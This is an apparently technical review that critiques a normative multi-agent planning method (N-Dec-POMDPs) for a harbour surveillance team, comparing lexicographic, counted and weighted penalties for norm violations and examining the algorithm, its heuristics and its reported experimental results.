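In one 20-step run in the harbour, the team spends a single step at rank 7 and then complies fully for 19 steps. In another, it spends all 20 steps at rank 6. The total rewards are −ε⁸ − 19ε¹⁴ and −20ε⁹, so the planner prefers the second run.

Outcomes at rank 6 violate only O3, and those at rank 7 also violate O1 or O5, the mildest norms. The planner therefore chooses 20 violations of O3 over one violation of O3 plus, for example, one violation of O5 (a step with the UAV exposed). This contradicts the severity order used to derive the ranks, in which O3 is more severe than O5.

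The levels in the original argument were levels of offences, such as robbery and murder, or restricted and secret. The harbour has three such levels, but its reward treats each of the 15 ranks as one. Ranks 6 and 7 differ by a single mild violation, yet the reward gives that difference more weight than any number of failures to intercept.

Gasparini and colleagues discuss a milder case of the same kind, in which two norms of incomparable severity, such as O1 and O5, are each violated once. If both violations fall in the same step, the history contains one step at rank 3. If they fall in different steps, it contains two steps at rank 2 and ranks as better. They defend this difference, where one might expect a tie, by saying that they aim to minimise the possible consequences of violations, not the sum of sanctions, and that two violations at once may well have worse consequences than two in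 succession. They concede that a higher rank doesn't guarantee worse consequences.

Failure makes the problem worse. Suppose the helicopter is watching the area but lacks the fuel to intercept, no patrol boat is on duty, and the UAV has seen an intruder. An attempt at interception works with probability 0.8. If it fails, assume that the UAV is exposed and the boat is neither intercepted nor reported. Looking only at the resulting state, the UAV's options are:

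| The UAV's choice | Probability | Violations | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept: succeeds | 0.8 | O1, O5 | 3 |
| Intercept: fails | 0.2 | O1, O3, O4, O5 | 13 |
| Keep watching and do nothing | 1 | O3, O4 | 11 |

Interception has a 20% chance of rank 13, while doing nothing never leads to a rank above 11. The lexicographic planner therefore does nothing and lets the boat through. If the UAV can report without leaving its watch, the planner would have it report, but would still rank inaction above interception. Yet Gasparini and colleagues write that intercepting would be better if no other agent is available. The reward they rejected, minus the rank, favors interception here, since the expected rank is 5 for interception and 11 for inaction.

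Very small chances of a grave violation also cause trouble. One team might comply fully except for a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching rank 11, where a boat is neither intercepted nor reported, for a single step. Another might intercept every boat but leave the area unwatched and the UAV exposed for all 20 steps, which keeps it at rank 5 for the whole run. The planner chooses the second team, and would do so however small the first team's chance of a violation was.

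Comparing policies strictly in order of severity can, in practice, make most of the ranking irrelevant. A less severe rank matters only if two policies tie exactly at every more severe rank. Policies that never commit the more severe violations tie at zero. But if every policy has some chance of committing a violation at a given rank, exact ties there are unlikely, and a difference in the ninth decimal place may decide the choice.

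Bonet and Pearl's own theory is less prone to this problem because it also ranks probabilities by order of magnitude. A chance of order ε² of a penalty of 1 counts as a penalty of order ε², the same as incurring a penalty two ranks lower with certainty. Gasparini and colleagues keep ordinary probabilities, so any positive chance of the worst rank stays at order ε⁰. To use the full theory, the designer would have to decide how many ranks a one-in-a-million chance should lower a penalty. She would have little basis for deciding, because the number of ranks, 15, depends on how the norms are worded.

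### Counting violations by severity

Gasparini and colleagues consider a reward that counts violations at each severity level instead of ranking whole worlds. The designer sorts the norms into levels with the same algorithm that sorted the worlds. A state with n violations at level l receives −n · ε^(L − l) for that level, where L is the number of the most severe level, and the state's reward is the sum over all levels. In the harbour, O3 and O4 are on the top level, O2 is in the middle, and O1 and O5 are at the bottom.

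This reverses the order of the two 20-step runs, because the run with one step at rank 7 has one top-level violation and the run at rank 6 has 20. It also makes the UAV intercept, since interception has 0.4 expected top-level violations and inaction has 2. Violations of O1 and O5 now carry the same penalty whether or not they occur in the same step.

Gasparini and colleagues object that it isn't clear how this reward could treat violating a contrary-to-duty norm as worse than violating its primary norm. The problem doesn't arise in a single world, because a team that neither intercepts nor reports violates both O3 and O4, which gives it two top-level violations instead of one. Calculating the counts for the harbour's worlds puts them in the same 15 ranks as before.

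The loss appears when rewards are summed over steps. One step with an unreported boat now carries the same penalty as two steps with a reported one, so the planner would accept one step without any response to avoid three steps with only a report. Under the original reward, it would not make that trade, however many report-only steps it avoided.

The designer can restore this priority by placing O4 above O3 in the severity order, which does not currently compare them. The four levels are then O4, O3, O2, and O1 together with O5. The 15 ranks stay the same, the two 20-step runs are still ordered correctly, and the planner gives unreported boats top priority.

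This repair may not be possible in other cases. Sorting norms into levels forces an order on norms that nobody compared, as sorting worlds did, so the designer should check the levels in the same way. Counting also doesn't help with very small chances. The team with a one-in-a-billion chance of ignoring a boat still loses to the team that never watches the area.

### Rulebooks for automated driving

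The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues avoid the problem of the two 20-step runs in a similar way. A rulebook scores a car's whole trajectory on each rule, then compares the scores according to the rules' priorities. It therefore adds up the violations of each rule before weighing one rule against another. The N-Dec-POMDP works in the opposite order: it first combines all the norms into a rank for each state, then adds up over time.

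To apply the rulebook method to the harbour, let each norm's score be the number of steps in which the team violates it. The run with one step at rank 7 scores 1 on O3 and, say, 1 on O5, while the run at rank 6 scores 20 on O3. The first run is better because it violates O3 less often, and O3 outranks O5.

A rulebook can also leave two histories unranked relative to each other. Suppose the team reports a boat but doesn't intercept it for three steps in one history, and leaves it unreported for one step in another. The scores on O3 and O4 are 3 and 0 in the first history, and 1 and 1 in the second. If the designer hasn't compared O3 with O4, neither history ranks above the other. Counting violations by level would rank the second history higher because it has two violations and the first has three, even though nobody had judged the two norms equally severe.

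If the scores become expected values, a planner can compare joint policies norm by norm. But if some norms are left unranked, there may be many policies that no other policy beats, and choosing among them takes either a complete order of the norms or a person's decision. The harbour norms could also use graded scores, as the rulebooks do, for example by measuring how far an intruder gets into the restricted area.

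### Slack between levels

Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, plan for a single agent whose objectives are ranked by importance. They allow slack, meaning the planner may accept a slightly worse result on a more important objective to improve a less important one. The planner first finds the best achievable value on the top objective and keeps every policy within a set distance of it. It then repeats this step for each remaining objective in order, considering only the policies it has kept.

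A slack of 0.001 expected steps is enough to offset the one-in-a-billion chance. The planner keeps both teams' policies when it compares them at rank 11, then chooses the fully compliant team at rank 5.

Slack works like a budget measured from the best achievable value. Unlike a fixed budget, it always leaves the planner at least one policy, because the best policy qualifies. But it shares the other weakness of budgets, which is that the planner will deliberately use the slack whenever this helps at a lower level.

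Slack can also make the choice between two policies depend on a third, as the invented policies from the earlier comparison of hard and soft constraints show.

| Policy | Expected steps, boat neither intercepted nor reported | Expected steps, boat only reported |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| E | 0 | 3.0 |

Suppose the slack is 0.05 on the worst violation and 0 on the next worst. If only A, B and C are available, the best value on the worst violation is 0.05. All three are within the slack, and the planner picks C. If E also becomes available, the best value falls to 0 and C no longer qualifies. The planner then picks A, so E changes the choice by lowering the threshold, even though E isn't chosen. Improving the search for policies may therefore change the team's behaviour even when the planner rejects every newly found policy.

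Correcting the comparison of the two 20-step runs would require slack of at least one whole step at rank 7, which would also let the agents commit a violation in every run. Slack addresses small differences in probability, while counting violations by severity addresses ranks that differ by a mild violation. The designer can use both, and then sets slack for four severity levels instead of 15 ranks.

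### Weights

The alternative is to give each norm a weight and minimise the expected total. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, do this for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. Its norms and their weights are:

- keep all rooms clean: 1
- do not talk to people while they are speaking: 5
- do not be damaged: 200
- do not injure people or allow them to be injured: 40,000

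The robot may suspend a norm for a step, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. When the robot meets a puddle that would damage it but will dry up by itself, it waits for three steps. The total penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for cleaning the puddle at once.

The choice is harder when broken glass could injure a person. The person enters the room with probability 0.125 per step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage. If it can warn the person, it risks interrupting a phone call to do so, then leaves the glass on the floor permanently. The penalty for this is 103.96, of which 100 is for never cleaning the room again.

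These weights already behave partly like levels. Violating the three lesser norms at every step forever adds up to a calculated penalty of 20,600, so no amount of untidiness, interruption and damage can equal one immediate injury. But discounting undermines this protection, because an injury 67 steps in the future counts for less than 20,600. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting the wrongness of future violations debatable, and they leave lexicographic ordering to future work.

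Under risk, the weights determine how much chance of one violation the robot will accept to avoid another. If leaving the glass for one step carried less than about a 0.5% chance of injury, the robot would leave it rather than damage itself. A lexicographic planner with injury on the top level would accept the damage to avoid any chance of injury above zero. The designer has to defend the 0.5% threshold, but at least she can state it and other people can dispute it.

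Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, use weights without probabilities. In their example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. Failing to move right violates a norm of weight 1, while moving right when a cyclist is there violates a norm of weight 2. If the car can't rule out a cyclist, it assumes the worst and stays where it is. With probabilities, the expected penalty for moving right would be twice the chance that a cyclist is there, and the penalty for staying would be 1, so the car should move whenever the chance of a cyclist is below a half.

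So weights alone don't keep a planner from overreacting to small chances. A worst-case rule treats a cyclist who is very unlikely to be there like one who certainly is, as a lexicographic planner would if the norm about the cyclist were on a higher level. Engesser and Ciabattoni argue that averaging over the possible situations would be unjustified, because the situations may not be equally likely. The harbour planner avoids this problem because it has probabilities.

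They also point out that any positive weights handle the basic contrary-to-duty case, because violating both the primary and secondary norms always gives a larger penalty than violating only the primary one. When several norms interact, the designer has to choose the weights to match the intended priorities.

For a run of fixed length, she can calculate the weights from the severity levels. Suppose O1 and O5 each have a weight of 1. In 20 steps, the team can violate them at most 40 times in total, so O2 needs a weight of 41. The same reasoning gives 861 for O3 and 18,081 for O4. With these weights, a sum ranks any two definite 20-step histories exactly as a lexicographic comparison of the four levels would. The largest weight is about 18,000 times the smallest, which double precision handles easily, unlike the factor of 10¹⁸ for the 15 ranks.

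The table compares four objectives on the cases described so far. In the columns for counted violations, O4 is above O3. The three histories are treated as harbour histories, where rank 3 stands for {O1, O5}, rank 4 for {O1, O2} and rank 6 for {O3}.

| Case | Minus the rank | Ranks, lexicographic | Counts by severity, lexicographic | Counts by severity, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃: best to worst | h₁, h₂, h₃ | h₃, h₂, h₁ | h₃, h₂, h₁ | h₃, h₂, h₁ |
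| One step at rank 7, or 20 at rank 6 | One at rank 7 | 20 at rank 6 | One at rank 7 | One at rank 7 |
| UAV intercepts, or does nothing | Intercepts | Does nothing | Intercepts | Intercepts |
| One-in-a-billion chance of an ignored boat, or 20 steps unwatched with the UAV exposed | Takes the chance | 20 steps unwatched | 20 steps unwatched | Takes the chance |

The weighted counts give the most plausible answer in every row. They also show that the argument about robberies and murder is an objection to weights that are too close together, not to addition, which the N-Dec-POMDP's reward also uses.

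The weights depend on the horizon. If the mission doubles in length, the weight of O4 must be 136,161 to keep the same guarantee. The weights also determine how much risk of one violation the planner accepts to avoid another. The penalty is 18,942 for one step with a boat neither intercepted nor reported, and 42 for one step with nobody watching, so the planner would accept a 0.2% chance of the first to avoid the second. If the port authority finds this chance too high, the designer can raise the weight of O4. If the authority refuses to accept any such chance, the lexicographic objective is the right one, and the authority should know what decisions it leads to.

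### Adding a mission goal

The reward in the N-Dec-POMDP measures only compliance. This is enough in the harbour, because the norms require what the mission requires, which is watching the area and stopping intruders. A team with a separate task, such as mapping the seabed, would receive no reward for it.

The designer could write the task as an obligation. Gasparini and colleagues mention this option but point out that it mixes social expectations with the agents' own goals. It also means the team either meets or fails the task in each state, so a half-finished map would count no more than having no map.

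A simple alternative is to add the mission as a further, less important term:

R(s, a) = −ε^(K − rank(s)) + g(s, a) · ε^K,

where g(s, a) is the progress made in that step. Since even the penalty for a compliant state, ε^(K − 1), is of a higher order than ε^K, the mission can never outweigh a violation. Kasenberg and Scheutz have a similar arrangement in mind when they suggest combining their method with an algorithm for pursuing goals. Their method first finds the actions with the lowest violation cost, and the other algorithm can then choose among them.

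The drawback is that exact ties are rare. If flying out to map the seabed raises the expected number of steps at rank 2 by a millionth, the team stays at home. Slack on the compliance levels solves this by letting the planner choose the best policy for the mission from a set that is nearly equivalent on compliance. When the reward counts violations by severity, the designer can also place the mission between two levels, for instance below surveillance (O2) and above secrecy (O5). The team would then reveal the UAV's position to map the seabed but wouldn't leave the area unwatched. The planner would still need slack on the levels above the mission.

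Shams, De Vos and colleagues put goals and norms on the same scale in *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*. Their single-agent planner maximises the total value of the goals a plan satisfies minus the total penalty for the norms it violates. A goal worth 10 therefore justifies any violations whose penalties total less than 10. A plan must also satisfy at least one goal to be valid, so the agent can't comply by doing nothing. For a team with severe norms, the designer would have to set the penalties high enough that no combination of goals could outweigh the worst violations. She can calculate them in the same way as the weights, adding the largest total value the goals could reach in a run to the sum that each severe norm's penalty must exceed.

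## Computing a joint policy for the team

Whatever the reward, the designer needs one local policy per agent, and the policies have to work well together. The obvious method, which works only for very small problems, is to list all the joint policies, calculate the expected reward of each and keep the best one.

For an agent with two actions and two possible observations per step, a deterministic policy specifies one action for the first step, one for each observation that may follow, one for each sequence of two observations, and so on. At horizon 3 this makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decisions, so the agent has 2⁷ = 128 policies. At horizon 4 it has 15 decisions and 32,768 policies, and two such agents have about 1.07 billion pairs of policies. At horizon 20, as in the harbour experiments, the number of policies for a single agent has more than 315,000 digits.

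The harbour agents have more options than this. With three boats present, the UAV has six possible actions, since it can monitor, report, change areas or intercept any one of the boats. Even if it observed only which boats it could see, it would have eight possible observations and more than 10⁵⁶ policies at horizon 3.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

A single agent with a partial view can replace its whole history with a belief state, which gives the probability of each state of the world given everything the agent has done and seen. Two histories that lead to the same belief state call for the same action. This no longer works in a team, because the helicopter's best action also depends on what the UAV is about to do, which depends on what the UAV has seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the resulting jump in difficulty to the lack of a common belief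 state.

Bernstein and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward, for horizons shorter than the number of states. If one agent sees the full state, a computer can decide this in polynomial time. The problem is PSPACE-complete for one agent with a partial view and NEXP-complete for two or more agents with separate views. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class, and some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the team's problem has none either. An exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

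Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover an n × n grid, under rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. In the team version, the environment draws two squares of the grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square. The team receives −1 if the answers break a rule, for instance if both agents have the same square and name different tiles, and 0 otherwise. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so neither can adapt its answer to the other's square, and each agent's policy must specify a tile for every square. The expected reward is 0 only if both policies describe the same valid tiling. For a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 squares, the environment needs only 40 steps to draw the two positions, but each policy has to cover more than a million squares.

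The rewards in this proof are only 0 and −1, which correspond to two ranks, compliant and violating, so shortening a long ranking would not remove the difficulty of planning. The proof also applies to hard constraints, because it concerns whether the team has a policy that never breaks the rules. Deciding whether the admissible set is empty is therefore already NEXP-hard.

A radio would solve the problem if sending messages carried no penalty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a channel which makes all observations public turns the team's problem back into a centralised one. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they considered. The two results are compatible because the worst case includes teams for which the penalty for sending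 a message outweighs its benefit. Goldman and Zilberstein also identify easier classes among problems in which the agents' movements and observations are independent and the team has a definite goal to reach, and they solve some of these in polynomial time. The harbour problem does not meet these conditions, since two agents can go after the same boat and what one does to the boat changes what the other sees.

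### Working backwards from the last step

Gasparini and colleagues therefore give up any guarantee of quality. They adapt Point-Based Policy Generation (PBPG), an algorithm that Wu, Zilberstein and Chen published in 2010. It builds the joint policy from the end of the run to the beginning:

1. Start with the last step, where a policy is just one action for each agent.
2. Choose some belief states that the team is likely to be in at that step.
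3. For each belief state and each joint action, build a candidate policy that begins with that action. Each agent then continues with one of the shorter policies kept from the previous round, depending on what it has just observed.
4. Improve these rules for continuing, one agent at a time, while the other agents' rules stay fixed. Stop when no agent can improve the result alone.
5. Keep the few best candidates and discard the rest.
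6. Go back one step in time and repeat from step 2, until the policies cover the whole run.

To evaluate a candidate q from a state s, the planner adds the immediate reward of its joint action a to the expected value of what follows:

V(q, s) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P(e | s′, a) · π(q′ | e) · V(q′, s′).

The sum runs over the next states s′, the joint observations e and the combinations q′ of shorter policies. The term π(q′ | e) is the probability that the agents continue with q′ after observing e, and equals the product of the agents' separate probabilities.

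Step 5 stops the number of policies from growing with the horizon, so memory stays bounded and running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In the experiments, the planner kept two policies per step because preliminary tests had shown no benefit from keeping more.

Under this limit, an agent chooses between at most two actions at each step after the first, because each kept policy begins with a fixed action. A helicopter that might have seen any one of three boats, or none, therefore cannot have a different response for each case. Besides the time, its only memory from step to step is one bit recording which of the two policies it is following.

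Improving one agent at a time can also get stuck. Suppose the patrol boat is going after one intruder and the helicopter after another, but each is closer to the other's target. If either switches alone, both pursue the same intruder and the result gets worse. The result improves only if both switch at once, and step 4 never tries that. PBPG avoids some of these cases because it tries every joint action at the start of a candidate, but the rules for continuing can still get stuck in the same way.

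### Two ways to improve an agent's rule

Step 4 of PBPG is a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. It suits the problem because the expected reward is linear in the probabilities that make up one agent's rule when the other agents' rules are fixed. But a linear program maximises a real number, whereas the reward of an N-Dec-POMDP is a series with one coefficient per rank.

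Gasparini and colleagues propose two solutions. The magnitude program replaces each series with the real-number substitute based on ρ, then solves a single linear program. The greedy program, the algorithm mentioned earlier, keeps the coefficients separate and works down from the worst rank without undoing earlier improvements.

The invented figures below illustrate the greedy program. The planner has kept two policies for the helicopter, one beginning with an interception and the other with monitoring. Each row gives the expected number of steps that a choice adds at two ranks, with the probability of the observation already included.

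| The helicopter observes | It continues with | Steps at rank 11 | Steps at rank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat | Interception | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A boat | Monitoring | 0.40 | 0 |
| No boat | Interception | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| No boat | Monitoring | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The program for rank 11 makes the helicopter intercept when it sees a boat, which gives a total of 0.16 steps. The helicopter's action when it sees nothing does not affect this total. The program for rank 6 must keep the total at or below 0.16, and within that limit it makes the helicopter monitor when it sees nothing.

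The result at a less severe rank may get worse only if the result at a more severe rank improves. Here, the helicopter accepts 0.05 steps at rank 6 to improve the result at a more severe rank.

To save time, the planner stops at the first rank where some violation remains. In the experiments, this was the first rank with a coefficient below −0.001. Gasparini and colleagues argue that the most severe ranks usually leave only a few policies to choose from, so the remaining programs would change little. In the example, though, the planner would stop after rank 11 and leave the "no boat" case unsettled. The helicopter might then fly to intercept a boat it has not seen.

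Neither program seems strictly necessary for this step. As printed, they optimise against one belief state at a time, and what an agent does after one observation adds to the total independently of what it does after another. The planner could therefore compare the series for the kept policies after each observation and choose the best. With two policies, this takes one lexicographic comparison per observation. This method gives the agent's exact best response at every rank, needs no value for ρ and leaves no reason to stop early.

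### Errors in the printed algorithm

The published pseudocode for the greedy method contains two mistakes. One is in the test for stopping early, which ends the work on an agent if the coefficient is greater than 0. All coefficients in this reward are zero or negative, so the test never succeeds and the program works through every rank. The test should check whether the coefficient is below zero by more than a small tolerance, as in the experiments.

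The other mistake is in the outer loop, which goes through the agents repeatedly. According to the text, the loop ends after a pass in which nothing changes, but in the pseudocode it ends when something has changed. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would stop after one pass if it found an improvement and repeat the same pass forever if it found none. The manuscript that Gasparini and colleagues deposited at the University of Southampton contains both errors. They also released their software, so a reader can check what the program used in the experiments does.

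### Planning for the most critical states

The result depends on the belief states chosen in step 2, because the planner tunes its policies only to those. The standard way to choose them starts with an easier problem, in which every agent sees the full state and all of them coordinate perfectly. The planner can compute the best policy for this problem, simulate it, and record which states the team tends to be in at each step. It also simulates agents that act at random, so that the sample includes states a competent team would avoid.

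Gasparini and colleagues add a filter called the most-critical-states (MCS) heuristic. For each state that the simulation reaches, it multiplies the probability of reaching the state by the value the fully observed team could expect from there on. Both the value and the product are series with negative coefficients. The heuristic keeps only the states whose product falls below a threshold τ and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The planner then concentrates on the situations most likely to end in a severe violation.

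If nobody interferes with three boats, in the long run exactly two are inside together about 16% of the time and all three about 2% of the time. If the heuristic keeps only these states, rescaling raises the probability of three boats used in planning to 11%, and the plan covers no situation with fewer than two boats inside. This emphasis is sensible if severity matters more than frequency, but the team's routine behaviour then depends on the random simulations.

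The recommended threshold is τ = cεᵏ⁺¹, where εᵏ is the leading power in the fully observed team's value at the start and c is "a small real". The number c has to be negative, since the filter would keep every state if c were positive. Even with a negative c, it keeps every state from which the worst reachable rank has any probability of occurring. In the harbour, where boats come and go at random, that would be nearly every state until close to the end of the run. A threshold of the form cεᵏ would separate the states better, because it would filter them by how many steps at the worst rank each is likely to cause. Gasparini and colleagues say that the best value depends on the scenario, and the time they saved suggests that their own threshold excluded more states.

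The fully observed value takes little compute but overestimates how well the team can do. Suppose a boat is inside the restricted area while the UAV and the helicopter are there without monitoring. A team that saw everything would respond at once, so the heuristic rates this state as fairly harmless. The real agents each see the boat with probability 0.15, and if their observations are independent, both miss it in 72% of steps. The heuristic can therefore discard a state that is dangerous because the agents are unlikely to see the boat.

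One variant samples from a joint policy the planner has already computed and uses the fully observed value only to judge how critical each state is. Gasparini and colleagues say this mixed version led to better policies, although they say the main results come from the simpler version.

In their two-page abstract of 2016, Gasparini and colleagues report results for the mixed version, planning in two rounds. In the harbour with two agents and three boats, the first round produced joint policies with an average value of −3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The second round started from one of these policies, drew its belief states from it and reached −2.7 × 10⁻²⁰. On this scale, the difference means that the first policies sometimes reached severe ranks that the second policies almost always avoided. The second round took about 13 minutes, so running the planner twice looks worthwhile.

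Because the norms in that experiment had deadlines, the record of pending duties raised the number of states from 781 to 28,360.

### The harbour experiment

The main experiment used the three versions of the harbour described at the start (two agents with three boats, three agents with two boats, and three of each), with the success and detection probabilities given there. The horizon was 20 because longer ones had not improved the plans in preliminary tests. Gasparini and colleagues ran the planner 20 times for each combination of version, linear program and heuristic, always from the same starting state.

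The table gives average results, with standard deviations after the ± sign. Values are in units of 10⁻²⁰, and closer to zero is better.

| Agents / boats | Program | Time in seconds, standard | Time in seconds, MCS | Value, standard | Value, MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 | Magnitude | 32 ± 3 | 27 ± 2 | −5.88 ± 0.004 | −5.88 ± 0.004 |
| 2 / 3 | Greedy | 31 ± 3 | 24 ± 3 | −5.88 ± 0.003 | −5.88 ± 0.003 |
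| 3 / 2 | Magnitude | 185 ± 16 | 147 ± 15 | −3.68 ± 0.004 | −2.69 ± 0.008 |
| 3 / 2 | Greedy | 112 ± 7 | 80 ± 8 | −3.28 ± 0.29 | −2.61 ± 0.05 |
| 3 / 3 | Magnitude | 7,609 ± 484 | 5,376 ± 578 | −4.61 ± 0.004 | −4.76 ± 0.03 |
| 3 / 3 | Greedy | 4,985 ± 483 | 3,236 ± 393 | −4.58 ± 0.03 | −4.70 ± 0.06 |

The greedy program and the heuristic together cut planning time in the largest version from 7,609 to 3,236 seconds. They saved 57% in both versions with three agents and 26% with two agents. The heuristic saved time in every comparison, but the greedy program made no significant difference with two agents and three boats. Gasparini and colleagues suggest that the team had too much to do in that version for the planner to discount any strategies easily.

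Solving several programs takes less time than solving one. Gasparini and colleagues explain that the program for the worst rank involves few non-zero numbers and that little is left to decide in the later ones. Stopping early also saves time. With three agents and three boats there are 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 joint actions, since the patrol boat cannot monitor. If the ranking has 15 levels, a full pass over three agents would take 8,100 programs for each belief state, or 2,700 if the planner stops at the fifth level.

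Computation time still grows steeply. Adding a third boat to the three-agent version multiplied it by 37 to 44, depending on the program and the heuristic. If a fourth boat had a similar effect, the fastest combination would need about a day and a half. This is acceptable for a plan the team uses for months, but not for one that must change with the day's norms.

### How good are the plans?

Gasparini and colleagues conclude that the faster methods lose no quality, and they report a p-value of 1.000 for the differences in value. The averages do not fit this. With three agents and two boats, the heuristic reduced the total penalty by 27% with the magnitude program, a gap more than a hundred times the larger standard deviation. With three boats, the heuristic made the result about 3% worse, and the gap with the same program was nearly six standard deviations. The Kruskal–Wallis test they used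 compares groups by sorting their results, so it should easily detect a difference between groups that overlap so little. One possible cause of the reported p-value is that the software treated numbers as small as 10⁻²⁰ as equal.

The p-values for time, by contrast, seem too large. The difference between 185 and 147 seconds is about eight times its standard error, which should give a p-value far below the reported 0.048. The averages still show a large gain in speed, better plans in one version and slightly worse plans in another, but the tests add little to this evidence.

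A larger problem is that readers cannot tell from a single number how the team behaves. The 2017 article does not state ρ, but the 2016 abstract gives it as 10⁵. If that value and the 15 ranks carried over, a value of −5.88 × 10⁻²⁰ means that the team spends about 5.9 of its 20 steps at rank 11, where a boat is neither intercepted nor reported but the UAV is monitoring and hidden. For three agents, using the greedy program with the heuristic, the figure is 2.6 steps with two boats and 4.7 with three.

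On the same assumptions, the teams spend almost no time at ranks 12 to 15, because a single expected step at rank 12 would raise the penalty by a factor of about 17,000. So when a boat goes unanswered, the UAV is almost certainly on watch and out of sight. This follows from the lexicographic reward, since a failed interception by the UAV would lead to rank 13. If this reading is right, the planner achieved perfect surveillance by leaving boats unanswered for up to 30% of the run, and the port authority might well prefer a different balance.

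These values also cannot show whether stopping early did harm. With ρ = 10⁵, even 20 extra steps at rank 10 would add only 0.0002 to a figure such as 5.88, which is less than the standard deviation. The claim that early stopping does not affect quality therefore holds only for the worst rank the team reaches. A table of expected steps at each rank, or of violations of each norm, would have shown whether there was harm at other ranks, and the planner has these numbers in memory.

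The other comparison was with random policies, which scored −0.91, −0.24 and −0.76 in the three versions. For any large ρ, a randomly acting team therefore spends up to 0.9 steps per run at the worst rank, while the planned teams almost never reach it. The planner is clearly useful, but random policies are easy to beat. A simple rule, such as "the UAV always monitors and the others intercept what they see", would have been a harder and more informative comparison.

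The experiment does not include a planner with ordinary penalties, even though the argument against such penalties motivates the approach. The magnitude program is in a sense one, since it adds up weights that rise steeply with rank. Its plans were nearly as good as those of the greedy program, which suggests that steep weights in ordinary software may be enough. The experiment did not test moderate weights, like those calculated from the severity levels. Gasparini and colleagues wrote that existing benchmark problems contained no norms, so they tested only on the harbour, with probabilities they chose to make the task challenging. It is unknown whether the gains in speed carry over to other problems.

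### Newer planners for teams

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) presents a solver for ordinary Dec-POMDPs that is guaranteed to converge and has each agent act on a compact summary of its history. The paper compares it on standard benchmarks with two strong alternatives, one that finds policies within a chosen distance of the optimum and one that uses a fast heuristic search. All three solvers handle several agents with separate views and require real-valued rewards.

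*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) solves much larger problems by planning for one agent at a time, as PBPG does in step 4. Its method requires that actions always have the expected effect and that the state fully determines the observations, so the only uncertainty is about the initial state. The paper warns against using the method where these conditions don't hold, and the harbour doesn't meet them because one in five interceptions fails.

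The designer can use a general solver without changing it by giving it the weighted counts of violations described earlier, with weights of 1, 41, 861 and 18,081 for the four severity levels. She should also have it report the expected number of violations at each level, because the weighted total, like the series, does not show them.

### Learning instead of planning

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and does not need a table of probabilities. Several recent methods handle ranked objectives. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adjusts a policy step by step so that improving a less important objective does not worsen a more important one. The paper argues against two common alternatives. Weighted sums require expert knowledge and much tuning, and methods that compute a whole range of trade-offs have to search that range for the policy with the right priorities,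 which takes a lot of computation as the number of objectives grows. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives an axiomatic foundation for lexicographic rewards in Markov decision processes, where one decision-maker sees the full state.

Among work on teams, *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a problem closer to the harbour example. Each agent acts on its own observations and receives a vector of rewards, made up of an infrequent team reward and feedback on objectives such as efficiency, cost or risk. The agents' interests only partly agree, so the method has to coordinate their preferences, whereas the harbour team has a single ranking for everyone but lacks shared information. *HyPOLE* (2026) also trains several agents with partial views. It guides them by hyperproperties, which are requirements on how several executions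 of a system relate to each other rather than on each execution alone.

Normative reinforcement learning usually keeps the agent's task reward and adds a second signal for the norms. One design is the restraining bolt, a separate component that monitors the agent and gives it extra reward for following a formal specification. The bolt can track duties that extend over time, such as reporting a boat within five steps. But when its signal is added to the task reward, the designer again has to decide how many small violations equal a large one. The basic bolt also restrains only one agent, so a duty such as O3, which any team member can fulfil, would need a component that observes the whole team.

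Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, address a different task, in which agents must work out the norms themselves. Each agent assumes that the others mostly follow a common set of norms and infers those norms from their behaviour. In the simulation, agents gather apples beside a river that slowly becomes polluted. An agent that sees others stop gathering apples to clean the river becomes more confident that cleaning is a duty. It then subtracts the expected penalty for violations from its own reward, with a separate penalty for each norm. Oldenburg and Tan report that this takes orders of magnitude less experience than learning norms from sanctions by trial and error.

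Their agents see everything, including each other's actions, so the method would need considerable changes for the harbour. It adds up the penalties for violations, as any weighted scheme does. The agent fulfils duties with deadlines in the order they arose, even if a later one is more serious. The assumption that norms are mostly obeyed could also mislead a newcomer to an overstretched team. If the team regularly fails to intercept boats because it has too few agents, the newcomer might conclude that interception is not a norm.

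The table shows which methods fit a team whose agents have separate views. It includes Wray and Zilberstein's single-agent planner, which uses slack between objectives, as mentioned in the discussion of the reward.

| Method | Several agents | Partial observation | Treatment of priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasparini and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Lexicographic, by rank |
| Wray and Zilberstein | No | Yes | Lexicographic, with slack |
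| *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* | Yes | Yes | One real-valued reward |
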